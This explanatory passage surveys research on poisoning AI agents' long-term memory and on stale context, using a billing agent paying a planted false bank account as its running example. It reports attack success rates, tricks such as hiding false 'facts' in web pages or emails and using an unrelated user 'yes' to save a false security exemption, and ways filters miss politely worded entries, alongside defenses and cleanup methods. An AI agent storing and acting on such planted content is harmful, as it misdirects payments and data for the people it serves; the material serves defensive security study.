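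GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the conversational memories when it controlled its own memory tool, the highest storage rate in the study. When a separate program watched the conversation and decided what to save, the rate was 75.0%. For memories about actions, the two rates were 91.5% and 46.5%. The rate also depended heavily on the attack's wording. An older method that hides the false memory in an invented user review got GPT-5.5 to save only 4.2% of the conversational memories, even when the model controlled the tool.

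For the later steps, the researchers put poisoned entries into a store alongside harmless ones and began new sessions without the original document. A separate model selected which memories to recall. The table shows the results for memories about actions when the new task was related to the false memory.

| Model | Stored, with its own memory tool | Recalled, if stored | Acted on, if recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
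| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much better at refusing to save false memories about actions, but it still acted on most of those it recalled, so a false entry remains dangerous if a cautious model saves it. Multiplying Sonnet's three rates gives an estimated attack success rate of about 4%. Pulipaka and colleagues measured the whole process and found that 3% to 66% of attacks on related tasks succeeded, depending on the model. For conversational memories, the range was 41% to 74%.

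Relevance made a large difference. When the new task was unrelated to the false memory, the system recalled it only 13% to 18% of the time, and at most 5% of attacks on actions succeeded from start to finish. Attackers can partly compensate by wording an entry to match the requests they expect. They would hardly need to in the Acme case, because any entry about Acme's refund account is relevant to every refund Acme requests.

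Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of the attacks by hand on the public web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. These tests show that the weakness exists in real products, but the researchers chose attacks that had already worked, so the rates don't apply to attacks in general.

Torres and colleagues found a similar pattern with GhostWriter, an attack on assistants that read email and calendar invitations. In one scenario, an email says that a colleague has a new address, and the agent later sends that colleague's mail to the attacker. Across five memory systems and four models, the agents stored about 98% of the poisoned messages, and the false memories changed the agents' behavior about 60% of the time. ExpeL, which treats memories as examples of past work, was less likely to follow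 the false ones than systems that treat memories as facts.

### Effects over many sessions

Testing whether a false memory fades or spreads requires more than one later session. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five memory systems by running agents through 155 task sequences of up to 60 sessions. They added one malicious instruction to one tool result, usually in the first session, then let the agent continue with ordinary work.

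In the sequences that stayed within one type of work, four systems stored at least a fragment of the instruction in about 98% of runs, but how often systems recalled it varied widely. A-MEM, which stores linked notes, recalled poisoned content in 90% of later sessions, while Graphiti, which stores facts as a network of relations, did so in 33%. In one run the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the instruction word for word, but its search returned only extracted facts that omitted it. Across the five systems, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 8% to 21% of later sessions, and 15% to 46% of runs had at least one affected later session.

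Yang and colleagues then had a model refine the malicious text for each memory system. With A-MEM, the share of runs with at least one affected session rose from 46% to 71%. With Letta, which keeps some memories permanently in the context, the share of all later sessions that were affected rose from 15% to 46%. This second increase occurred mostly because the agent acted on the memory more often after recalling it.

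The attack was also less effective when an agent's memory already held harmless conversations. In one part of the study, the agents began with about 50 of these, and the attack succeeded in at most 5% of later sessions. Letta's recall of poisoned content fell from 56% to 8%, and the attack never affected its later behavior. Tests that begin with an empty memory therefore probably overstate the risk to an assistant someone has used for a year. But with Memora, another of the five systems, 45% of runs still had at least one affected session. A company that makes thousands of payments could lose money even if a poisoned memory affected only a few of them.

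*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that shares its name with Wang and colleagues' attack, examines how harm is distributed among memory entries, using 1,227 cases of three kinds. In the simplest kind, one entry is openly harmful, such as a false address for a company's software service. In the second, the harm is split among several entries that look innocent separately. For example, one might mention a new server, another might say that it is faster, and a third might give its address. In the third kind, an entry matters only in a certain situation, such as an instruction to copy an outsider on the monthly financial report.

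Without defenses, the poisoned memories produced the attacker's intended response in 45%, 52% and 77% of these cases, respectively, averaged over ten models. Split entries did less damage than they might have because the attack works only if the search returns all the pieces together.

In an article for Stuff, researchers describe another study, which covered 2,614 simulated sequences of steps involving agents with memory. The types of attack included poisoning a chain of steps, rewriting the agent's policies and planting a trigger for later. The researchers emphasize that a poisoned agent may work normally for days before it recalls the false information. Short safety tests are therefore a weak guide, because they may end before the trigger appears.

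All three studies used simulations. Yang and colleagues' study is the most informative about how long poisoned content lasts, because their agents kept updating their memories after the attack. Gao and colleagues' study is more useful for judging defenses, because they tested twelve on the same cases.

### Reports about real products

Security researchers have demonstrated memory poisoning on products that people use. Dash and colleagues cite reports on Google's Gemini and on Amazon Bedrock, a service for building agents. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an analysis by the security company Forcepoint in which an assistant stores hidden text from a web page about travel disruption as a "fact" and trusts it in unrelated tasks weeks later. Forcepoint lists earlier demonstrations against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot.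 According to ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?*, the planted information could be a fake supplier, support contact or security rule. A fake supplier in the memory of an agent that pays invoices would work much like Acme's false account number.

Coding agents also have memory, often in ordinary files that they read when they start work. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies malicious instructions embedded in such files, in stored preferences and in knowledge bases. It tests Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with two models from each company. The tests took place in an artificial workspace, so they are evidence about the products' weaknesses, not about attacks on users.

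In February 2026, Microsoft's security team reported on what it calls AI recommendation poisoning, the manipulation of an assistant's memory for profit. Pulipaka and colleagues give the example of a marketing page that gets an assistant to remember that the user prefers a certain brand of drink. The assistant would then favor that brand whenever the user asked for shopping advice. The harm to each user may be small, but the technique is the same one used to plant a false bank account in memory, and a business has a reason to try it on many people at once.

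There is much less evidence of criminals using poisoned memories to steal money or data. Yang and colleagues cite a May 2026 report by the security company Socket about a campaign to steal cryptocurrency through 34 malicious software packages. But malicious packages can also steal without using an agent's memory, so the campaign's size is weak evidence of how common memory poisoning is. The demonstrations show that the attack is feasible, and the Microsoft report suggests a commercial motive, but neither measures how often real attacks happen. It is reasonable to think that criminal use is still rare, but an attack that stays dormant for months and leaves only a plausible note behind would be easy to miss.

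### Screening entries before and after storage

The easiest defense would be to reuse filters designed for prompt injection. Dash and colleagues tried four on MPBench. The best, PromptArmor, uses a large language model to examine incoming text. It detected 68% of attacks and raised false alarms on 1% of harmless examples. It caught 84% of attacks with explicit commands or other visible patterns but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. Retraining PIGuard, a smaller detector, on memory attacks raised its overall detection rate from 38% to 48% and its false alarm rate from 0.3% to 5.3%.

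Torres and colleagues found an even larger gap when they ran PromptArmor with GPT-5.4-mini. PromptArmor caught 85% of their messages when the wording was commanding and 6% when it was polite or descriptive. The filter reacted mainly to authoritative language, so it missed most plainly worded false memories, much as other filters miss false facts in retrieved documents.

Developers can also tell the model not to save anything from outside content. Pulipaka and colleagues tested several versions of this instruction, including one that an automated process had optimized. On Kimi, the optimized version reduced storage of conversational memories from 95% to 6%. When the attack was adapted to the new instruction, storage rose to 65%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini stayed at zero in the same test. With the instruction in place, the models still saved things that users asked them to save. But the instruction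 depends on the model that reads the attack, and it can't directly control a separate program that writes memories afterward.

*Write-time screening* puts a check between the decision to save and the store. Torres and colleagues' version, AM-Sentry, has three levels of strictness. In the middle level, a model scores each candidate entry from 0 to 1 for the entry's future usefulness u, the reliability r of its information and how identifiable and trusted its origin o is. It also gives the entry's type a score t, which is 1 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. Ordinary code then computes

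usefulness = 0.6u + 0.4r

vulnerability = t(1 − o)

The system saves an entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction from an untrusted email, with o = 0.2, has a vulnerability of 0.8, so the system rejects it. But if the model classifies Acme's new bank account as a fact, the entry's vulnerability is 0 no matter who sent it. With u = 1, the entry also passes the usefulness test even if r = 0, so the system saves the false claim.

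At the middle level, agents using GPT-5.4-mini still saved 71% or more of the polite attack messages. The strictest level uses a seven-point checklist that covers, among other things, whether the entry could change the agent's behavior, whether it contradicts other memories and whether anyone can verify it. A second model checks for signs that the attack has manipulated the first. This reduced storage to an average of 15% with three of the models, but the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, still admitted 77%. The agents' performance on normal work declined only slightly.

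Gao and colleagues' check for consistency when entries are written to memory reduced successful attacks from 45% to 5% for single harmful entries, but only from 52% to 23% for harmful content split across entries and from 77% to 28% for entries that wait for a trigger. Even a capable screening model faces this limit, because when it evaluates an entry, the other pieces may not exist yet, and the situation that makes the entry harmful hasn't occurred.

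A second check at recall can use information that was unavailable when the entry was written, such as the current request and the other retrieved entries. AM-Sentry's recall check drops entries that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information or contain instructions from untrusted sources. Together with the strictest write-time level, it reduced the attack success rate to below 12% with three models and to 20% with Llama. Gao and colleagues combined a write-time check, a filter for unusual entries and a preference for reliable sources at recall. This reduced the attack success rate from 63% to 11%, while accuracy on clean tasks fell by less than one percentage point.

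Both results come from attacks that didn't adapt to the defense. Given what happened to Kimi's storage rate, an attacker who knew the checks would probably do better.

### Quarantine, confirmation and expiry

*Quarantine* lets an agent keep a doubtful entry without using it. The billing agent could store Acme's alleged new account number but exclude it from payments until somebody confirms it. Dash and colleagues recommend, but didn't test, recording where each entry came from so that systems can demote or quarantine entries from untrusted sources. The closest evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who tested a search that favors reliable sources. It reduced the success rate of attacks split across entries from 52% to 17%, probably because it often kept at least one necessary piece out of the context. The success rate of attacks with a single harmful entry hardly changed, falling from 45%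 to 44%. Lowering an entry's rank does little if it is still the best match, so quarantine would need to exclude it completely.

*User confirmation* in a conversation is weak evidence of consent, because the user may be saying yes to something else. In one type of attack in MPBench, a document tells the agent to save a false security exemption if the user says yes. The agent then asks the user an unrelated question, the user agrees, and the agent saves the exemption. OpenClaw stored 68% of the entries in attacks of this kind, its highest rate for any attack, and HERMES stored 76%.

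A better confirmation request would come from software outside the model and show the exact entry and its source. This design, which MPBench didn't test, would stop the trick with the unrelated question. It might not stop a believable lie, because an employee who sees "Acme has changed banks" may well approve the entry. The company should confirm payment details with Acme, through a contact it already had, rather than with whoever is using the agent.

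*Expiry* deletes an entry after a set time or stops the agent from using it until someone renews it. This limits how long a poisoned entry stays usable, and also helps with memories that were once true but are now out of date. Yang and colleagues didn't test expiry, but they observed how the effect of poisoning changed over time without it. In sequences of up to 60 sessions, the effect declined in four of the memory systems as more sessions passed after the attack. With Letta, poisoning affected about 15% of sessions throughout, including those more than 30 sessions after the attack. Without expiry, some systems may therefore keep using a poisoned entry indefinitely.

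A time limit can also fail if using an entry copies its contents into a new one. When the billing agent pays the false account and saves a record of the payment, the account number appears in a new entry with a new date. A summary written the following month may copy it again. Expiry works only if each copy keeps the date of the original information.

### Removing a poisoned entry and its copies

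Poisoned content can persist in an agent's memory because nobody suspects it. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Misattribution Gap* that when an agent misbehaves, developers tend to blame the model and respond by testing or retraining it. Attackers can exploit this habit. If the cause is a false entry in the memory store, a retrained model will still read that entry, so investigators should check what the agent recalled before the harmful action.

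Deleting the original poisoned entry may not remove all the poison from an agent's memory. Yang and colleagues tracked whether later recalls contained the original poison, newer entries derived from it, or both. With their refined attacks, between 37% and 63% of the sessions that recalled poison included a derived entry, depending on the memory system. Deleting only the original would have left poison in all of those sessions. The poison spread even though the researchers excluded recalled memories from the record the agent used to write new ones. The agent had repeated the poison in its own actions and answers, which became part of that record.

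A complete cleanup therefore has to follow the content from entry to entry. If the system keeps a record of which entries were in the context when it wrote each new one, it can treat those links as a graph. Write a → b if entry a was in the context when the agent wrote entry b. The entries to examine are then the poisoned entry e and everything reachable from it:

D(e) = {e} ∪ {b : there is a path from e to b}

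For Acme, D(e) might contain the false account number, a record of the $400 payment, a monthly summary and a skill for processing refunds. It would probably also contain many harmless entries, since an entry can be in the context without affecting what the agent writes. Deleting all of D(e) would be safe but wasteful. It would be better to take every entry in D(e) out of use, delete those that repeat the poison, and rewrite the summaries and skills from sources outside D(e). Editing the false number out of a summary is riskier, because other sentences may depend on it, such as a statement that Acme's account has already been verified.

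Without such records, the company can restore a copy of the memory from before the attack. This erases whatever the agent has learned since then, although the company can replay later sessions that didn't involve the poisoned material. Searching the memory for the false number is faster, but it can miss paraphrases and won't find a skill that refers to the saved account without including the number.

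Some copies of a poisoned entry may also be outside the memory store. HERMES puts a fixed copy of its memory into the context at the start of each session, so a session that is already open can keep using an entry after its deletion. Someone has to end those sessions before the agent resumes work. The original email or document also has to be deleted or moved out of the agent's reach, because the agent may otherwise read it and save the same claim again. The payment records should stay in the company's accounts even if the agent can no longer recall them, because they show where the money went.

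Gao and colleagues provide some evidence that removing poisoned entries works when all of them are removed. They took cases in which poisoned memory had produced the attacker's response, removed the poisoned entries from what the agent recalled and ran the same task again. The response became correct in 96% of cases with a single harmful entry, 89% with split entries and 92% with an entry that waited for a trigger. But the researchers had planted the entries themselves, so they knew which ones to remove, and they removed them only for the repeated task. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how well a company could find and delete the copies in a memory used for months.

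## How does outdated context lead to wrong or unauthorized actions?

Acme's refund can also go to the wrong account without an attacker, for example if the billing agent uses an account number it saved before Acme changed banks. Stale context is content or authority that was valid when stored or checked but is no longer valid when the agent uses it. Context goes stale in three ways: newer information replaces a stored fact, the world changes between the agent's check and its action, or someone revokes a permission but a copy of it still works. All three can happen by accident, and an attacker can also cause or exploit them.

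| What is out of date | By accident | With an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A stored fact | Acme changes banks, and nobody updates the agent's memory. | A former employee, still in the agent's memory as Acme's billing contact, asks for a refund. |
| Something the agent has just checked | A member of staff refunds the invoice moments after the agent reads it. | The owner of a web page changes a price or a button moments after the agent reads the page. |
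| A permission | Acme cancels its contract, but the agent's credential for Acme's records works until it expires. | Someone who has stolen the credential makes as many calls as possible before it expires. |

### Facts that newer information has replaced

Models handle explicit corrections well. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) tested frontier models on made-up histories with updates of the form "X is now Y," and they answered every question correctly as long as the whole history was in the context. But people rarely announce changes so clearly. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies "implicit conflict," in which a later remark invalidates an earlier memory without mentioning it. For example, a user says that they cycle to work every day, and months later asks how to recover from a broken leg. After that question, an assistant that plans the user's commute should stop recommending the bike.

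Some of these conflicts concern a single attribute, such as a user who lives in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland. Others depend on a chain of consequences, as with the leg and the bike. The STALE benchmark has 400 scenarios of both types, and hides the two relevant conversations among unrelated ones, up to 150,000 tokens (word fragments) in total. Each scenario comes with three queries, or probes, which makes 1,200 altogether:

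- *State resolution* asks directly whether the old fact still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
- *Premise resistance* makes a request that assumes the old fact, such as a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day.
- *Implicit policy adaptation* makes an ordinary request that depends on the new fact without mentioning either one, such as a commute plan for the week.

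The table gives some of the results, averaged over the two types of conflict. Chao and colleagues ran LightMem, a memory system, and CUPMEM, their own prototype, with the small model GPT-4o-mini.

| System | State resolution | Premise resistance | Implicit policy adaptation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
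| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest overall among existing systems, at 55.2%. It usually recognized an outdated fact when asked about it, but accepted the same fact most of the time when a request assumed it was still true. This matters for agents because people's requests often contain assumptions. A user at Acme who asks for a refund "to the usual account" assumes the agent knows which account that is. The former employee in the first table would benefit from the same weakness, although Chao and colleagues didn't test deliberate attacks.

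In the premise-resistance probe, LightMem retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time but still gave a wrong answer in 99% of those cases. The main problem arose earlier, when it saved the new information. The old entry was among its top three matches 60.5% of the time, but LightMem identified only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update, so both versions stayed in memory.

CUPMEM makes this decision explicitly. Whenever new information arrives, a model looks for older entries that it might affect and decides whether to keep each one, replace it, mark it as stale or mark the current value as unknown. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly through better answers to the first two probes. CUPMEM did worse than Gemini on ordinary requests. Its designers wrote the benchmark, though they fixed CUPMEM's categories before the evaluation. A memory that lets new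 information invalidate old entries may also be easier to poison, since a planted note about Acme's new bank looks like a genuine update. STALE contains no false updates, so it can't measure that risk.

Some of STALE's expected answers are debatable. In one example, a user who has grown used to life in Portland later mentions finding a scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat. The expected answer is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but a careful assistant might reasonably ask whether the user has moved. The tested models are also no longer the newest, and the large gap between Gemini and the others suggests that scores can rise quickly.

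In *MEME*, Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues also tested whether memory systems can work out how a change affects other facts that depend on it. Six systems averaged 2.9% on these questions, and 1.4% on questions where a change had made an earlier answer uncertain. Better prompts and most stronger models didn't help much. An agent that kept its memory in files and ran on Claude Opus 4.7 partly closed the gap, but cost about 70 times as much as the baseline.

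Patel's study tests separately whether a model can read an update and whether it can remember one. It uses 78 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long conversations, and each question is about a fact that a user states and later changes. GPT-5.4 answered 92% correctly with all the relevant conversations in its context. When it instead read one conversation at a time and kept its own notes, which it could rewrite within a 300-character limit, accuracy fell to 77%. The model got 13 questions right only with the full text and one right only with its notes.

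Not all of those extra errors were stale answers. When asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her, because the fact was no longer in its notes. For an agent that handles money, this is safer than a stale answer, since an agent that detects a missing account number can look it up. Three hundred characters of notes is also only a few sentences. Patel tried a larger memory in a smaller test of GPT-4.1-mini with 25 questions. Making the conversations 24 times longer reduced accuracy from 68% to 28%, and expanding the notes by the same factor left it at 28%. Each question counted for four percentage points, so the test could have missed a modest benefit.

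Training may help. Patel trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on made-up histories and rewarded it for giving the current value. Its score on the real questions rose from 7 to 13 out of 78. This was a single training run, and GPT-5.4 still scores far higher without such training.

### Deciding which old facts to check

If each memory links to its source record, an agent can check the memory instead of trusting it. But each check takes time and a tool call, so an agent with many memories will check only some of them. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, tested which ones agents choose. In the main experiment, an agent takes over a business with declining results. It inherits six one-line memories and may inspect the source records of two. According to one memory, a targeted discount lost customers and nobody should use it again. A later record withdrew that ban.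 An agent that checks this memory's source receives both the old record and the correction, so one check is enough to find out that the ban was withdrawn.

The agents made that check, requesting the record behind the ban, in only about 20% of episodes. Where the ban had been withdrawn, 77.3% of their decisions still followed it. The figure was 74.7% both in a repetition with new wording and in a separate scenario about choosing a supplier. When Nakayashiki used one of the agent's two checks on the right record, decisions matching the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150, so the models could use the correction once it was in their context.

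The memory's wording affected whether agents checked it. When Nakayashiki replaced both the ban and the reported loss of customers with neutral statements, agents inspected the memory's source in 67% of episodes. A firm warning seems to discourage checking, perhaps because the matter looks settled. The agents erred on the side of caution by avoiding a discount they were allowed to use. The study didn't test withdrawn permissions, where the same failure to check would lead an agent to do something no longer allowed.

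In a follow-up, Nakayashiki added the date of the latest source record to every memory, which would have revealed that a newer record existed. This barely changed which memories the agents checked. A one-sentence rule telling agents to prefer checking memories that state a limit on something they might do worked much better, raising the share of decisions that matched the current record by 89 percentage points. The rule suited this scenario because the stale memory restricted the most tempting option. It wouldn't direct the billing agent to Acme's account number, which isn't a limit on anything. Letting agents inspect more records also helped. They checked the outdated ban 17% of the time when they could inspect two of the six records and 89% when they could inspect four. These constructed scenarios don't measure how often real memories go out of date.

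### Changes between checking and acting

A fact can also become outdated within a single turn of the agent's loop. Suppose the refund request for Acme reaches both the billing agent and a member of staff:

1. The agent fetches the invoice and sees that nobody has refunded it yet.
2. The model spends several seconds working out its next call.
3. During those seconds, the member of staff refunds the invoice.
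4. The refund tool runs with the values the model chose, and Acme receives a second $400.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, or TOCTOU. In its classic form, a program with special privileges checks that a file name refers to a harmless file, but an attacker points the name to another file before the program opens it. The two main remedies that operating systems offer are to let the program keep using the file it checked instead of looking up the name again, or to let it check and open the file in one indivisible operation.

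Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, point out that agents browsing the web have no such operation, because a browser can't freeze a page while a model decides what to do. They define the problem as follows. Let s_c be the state of the page at the time of the check, s_u its state at the time of use, and Bind(a, s) whatever action a refers to in state s. The agent is vulnerable if

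s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

The second condition excludes harmless changes, such as a new comment at the bottom of the page. Which changes it excludes depends on what Bind includes. In the refund example, the call refers to the same invoice throughout, so Bind would have to include the invoice's status as well as its number.

Many of these changes are accidental. Jiang and colleagues show how an advertisement on the Forbes home page can load after an agent has chosen where to click and cover that spot, so the agent clicks the advertisement instead. An agent may also decide to buy something because the price is within the user's budget, but the price may rise before the agent confirms the purchase. Other actions are valid only for a limited time, such as entering a one-time code, and an agent that keeps retrying after the code expires can lock the user out.

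A hostile website can deliberately time such changes. It needs no access to the agent and no hidden instructions, so a prompt injection filter would not detect the attack. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents on real and artificial websites and found that the vulnerability was widespread.

The agent's slowness gives these changes time to happen. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) timed an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 as it carried out ten ordinary desktop tasks. The delay between the screenshot and the resulting click or keystroke averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Faster models would shorten this delay but couldn't eliminate it.

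Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied the same problem in agents that call tools. Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, consists of the 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. They judged by hand that 56 of these could go wrong if something changed between a call that reads information and a later call that relies on it. They then tried three defenses with GPT-4o:

- A model rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that check something early and act on it later. The number of vulnerable plans fell only from 55 to 53, probably because the tasks were specific enough to dictate the steps.
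- A monitor looked for risky pairs of tool calls. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% of those that GPT-4o planned.
- Software combined risky pairs into single tools. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap between the two calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

Together, the defenses reduced the share of executed runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks. The 12% looks low, given that GPT-4o's plans were vulnerable in 55 of the 66 tasks. It may include only the vulnerabilities the monitor detected, since 14% of 55 is about eight tasks, or 12% of 66. Either way, the figures count opportunities for something to go wrong, not successful attacks.

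The shorter gap is probably the more useful result, but a combined tool gives the model no chance to examine the first step's output before the second step runs. That is acceptable for looking up an address and immediately using it. It wouldn't work for Acme's refund, because the model has to read the invoice to decide whether Acme paid twice.

Another approach is to give the model time to plan and have software check for changes just before the action. Jiang and colleagues' defense records changes to the page while the model is planning. If a change could affect the pending action, the software cancels it and tells the user. This shortens the dangerous period from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. Xu's version checks before each click whether the screen or the list of open windows has changed, which adds less than 0.1 seconds. It caught all 180 simulated attacks that altered the screen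 or the windows, with no false alarms, but almost none of those that changed how a web page worked without altering its appearance. Xu assumes that the attacker can already run software on the user's computer, which gives them much more power than owning a website the agent visits.

### Permissions that survive their revocation

Checking every permission with a central server would slow down a large system, so software often works from copies. A credential, for example, is a copy of the agent's permissions at the time of issue, and other services accept it until it expires. If an administrator revokes a permission before then, a service that checks only the credential will still treat the permission as valid.

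Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares this to a processor working from an outdated copy of its memory, and calculates how much an agent can do in the interval. If the agent makes v calls per minute and its credential remains valid for T minutes after the revocation, it can make up to

v × T

unauthorized calls. At 100 calls a minute, a credential with 60 minutes left permits 6,000. A person making one request a minute could make only 60, so an expiry time that is tolerable for employees can be far too long for agents.

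The alternative is to limit the number of calls. Suppose each credential is good for n = 50 calls, after which the agent has to request a new one. The server knows about the revocation and refuses, so the agent can make at most 50 unauthorized calls however fast it works. Parakhin compared four methods in a simulation, shown here with each of its abstract time steps as one minute:

| Method | Unauthorized calls at 100 per minute |
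|---|---|
| The credential expires 60 minutes after the revocation | 6,000 |
| The agent checks for revocations periodically and learns of this one after 24 minutes | 2,400 |
| The server sends out a notice that takes 5 minutes to arrive | 500 |
| The credential allows 50 calls | 50 |

These figures follow directly from the formulas, so the simulation confirms the arithmetic and doesn't measure any real service. Parakhin works for Okta, which sells identity and access software.

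A limit on calls applies to each permission separately, so with a limit of 50, ten agents with a credential each could make 500 calls between them. It is also a poor safeguard for slow agents. An agent that makes two calls a day could keep using a revoked credential for 25 days before reaching the limit. In Parakhin's simulation of a bank with slower agents, a limit of 60 calls did no better than an expiry time, allowing about 32 unauthorized operations compared with 30. Setting both a call limit and an expiry time solves the problem with slow agents, because an agent can then make no more than the smaller of v × T and n calls.

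Fifty calls may still be too many. Fifty $400 refunds add up to $20,000, and Parakhin notes that an attacker could choose the most damaging calls. A refund tool probably needs a fresh check on every call, while a tool that reads public documentation doesn't.

Search indexes can also hold copied permissions. To answer quickly, a search system may store each document's text with a copy of its access list, which names the people and programs that can read it. Suppose the company removes the billing agent from a contract's access list. The system that holds the original contract will refuse the agent immediately, but the search tool can keep returning passages from the contract until the index next copies the list. That takes up to an hour if the index updates hourly, and it can take indefinitely long if updates fail and nobody notices. The allowlist doesn't prevent this, because the agent is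 still allowed to use the search tool.

The search tool could check the original system to confirm that the agent still has access to each of the five or ten best matches before adding them to the context. This takes much less work than checking the whole index. It stops the agent from seeing documents it has lost access to, but it can't recover documents that the index wrongly leaves out because someone granted access only recently.

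Like a poisoned memory entry, a deleted contract can survive in derived copies, such as passages in the search index or a sentence in a summary. In *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) describe how agent software spreads a single conversation over a transcript, exported memories and several caches, which store earlier work for reuse. These parts update at different times, so a deletion can reach one and miss another. In Google's Agent Development Kit, for example, filtering removed messages out of one view of a conversation doesn't stop the component that exports memories from using them. Zhang and colleagues argue that every component should check whether information is still valid when using it, rather than assume that a deletion recorded elsewhere has taken effect. The links between memory entries that help clean up poisoned memory would also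 help with deletions.

Revoking access also doesn't remove what the agent has already read. Parakhin gives the example of an agent that has read 50 records and still has them in its context after losing its credential. To contain the information, the company would have to end the session and find whatever the agent saved from it.

Sometimes a permission stays in place because nobody thinks to revoke it. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) reviews 39 papers and traces several apparently separate problems to authorization that is "checked once and trusted forever." These problems include time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaws, plugins that keep their access indefinitely after one approval, and permissions that outlast the subtask they were meant for. PORTICO, one of the systems reviewed, addresses the last problem by withdrawing each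 permission as soon as its subtask ends.

### Approvals for an earlier version

An approval can remain formally valid after the thing it covers has changed. In Zhang and colleagues' example, two sessions of a coding agent work on the same file. The first session asks to overwrite it, and the request waits in a queue. While it waits, the second session gets its own approval and saves a newer version. When the first request comes up, the software confirms who made it, which file it concerns, what operation it involves and that nobody has revoked the permission, but it doesn't check whether the file is still the version the reviewer had in mind. The request passes, and the old text replaces the new.

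Binding the approval to a specific revision of the file closes this gap. The software records the revision number with the approval and compares it with the current number just before writing. If the numbers differ, the software doesn't write to the file. Zhang and colleagues observed the harmful overwrite once in a live system. In controlled tests, this check blocked all 160 conflicting writes. The conflicts were prearranged, so the tests show that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often such conflicts arise.

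A manager's approval of Acme's refund would cover a specific amount and specific versions of the invoice and Acme's account record. If Acme changed banks while the request was waiting, the account record would get a new version number and the payment would stop, even if neither the agent nor the manager knew about the change.

Version numbers can also apply to the agent's authority as a whole. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent whose order is approved under version 41 of its authority and then waits in a queue. New evidence, such as a severe market disruption, leads the system to reduce the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. The software that submits orders rejects the waiting one because it carries the old number, and the agent has to ask again under the new limit. Nobody edited a policy or revoked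 a credential, so a system that watched only for those events would have let the order through. Shajari, an independent researcher, tested the design only in simulated trading.

The version comparison has to happen where the action takes effect. If the billing agent's software compared versions and then put the payment in another queue, the approval could become outdated again before the money moved.

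### What the remedies cost and what they miss

An *expiry time* is easy to add, but age alone doesn't reveal whether something is still valid. Suppose customers change banks once every ten years on average, at random times. The chance that an account number is still correct a year after the agent saved it is

e^(−0.1) ≈ 90%

Deleting entries after a year would therefore discard mostly correct numbers, while keeping the old number of a customer who changed banks last week. Deleting them after 30 days would keep the share of wrong numbers below 1%, but the company would have to confirm each number about twelve times a year, or roughly 120 times for every real change. Expiry works better for information that goes out of date on a known schedule, such as a quote that is valid for a week.

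Dates are more useful for comparing two entries than for judging one. *MoM* (2026) describes a memory system that looks for retrieved entries with similar meanings and different dates, then asks a model whether they give different values for the same thing. If the model detects a conflict, the software drops the older entry, so the model doesn't have to work out which is newer. A method like this could handle two account numbers for Acme, but it would probably miss the broken leg and the bike because they are not two values of one thing. It also couldn't detect an outdated account number if the agent's memory contained no newer one to compare it with.

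*Version numbers* avoid guesswork about age because the number changes when the information does. They work only if the source updates the number and the software compares it. Giving the model every version and letting it choose can lead to more wrong answers. In a test reported in *Ground Truth First* (2026), the model gave 72 correct answers out of 81 when its memory stored each version as a separate dated record, and 79 when the memory described the history in ordinary prose. The separate records reintroduced outdated values into the model's context. Old versions are worth keeping for audits, but the software should usually leave them out of the agent's context.

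*Rereading the source* before acting is the most direct way to keep the billing agent from using an outdated account number for Acme. The agent can already fetch Acme's account record, so it has little reason to rely on a number from its memory. It could save only a note of where the number is kept. Rereading doesn't help with facts that have no official source, such as a user's habits, or when the source itself is outdated or an attacker has changed it.

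Rereading also leaves a short gap before the action. Software can close this gap with a conditional operation, in which the payment system pays only if Acme's account record is still at version 7 and the invoice is still unrefunded. The system that holds the records has to check both conditions and make the payment in one step. Many databases can do this for their own data, but an agent working through a web page or an outside company's service usually can't request such an operation.

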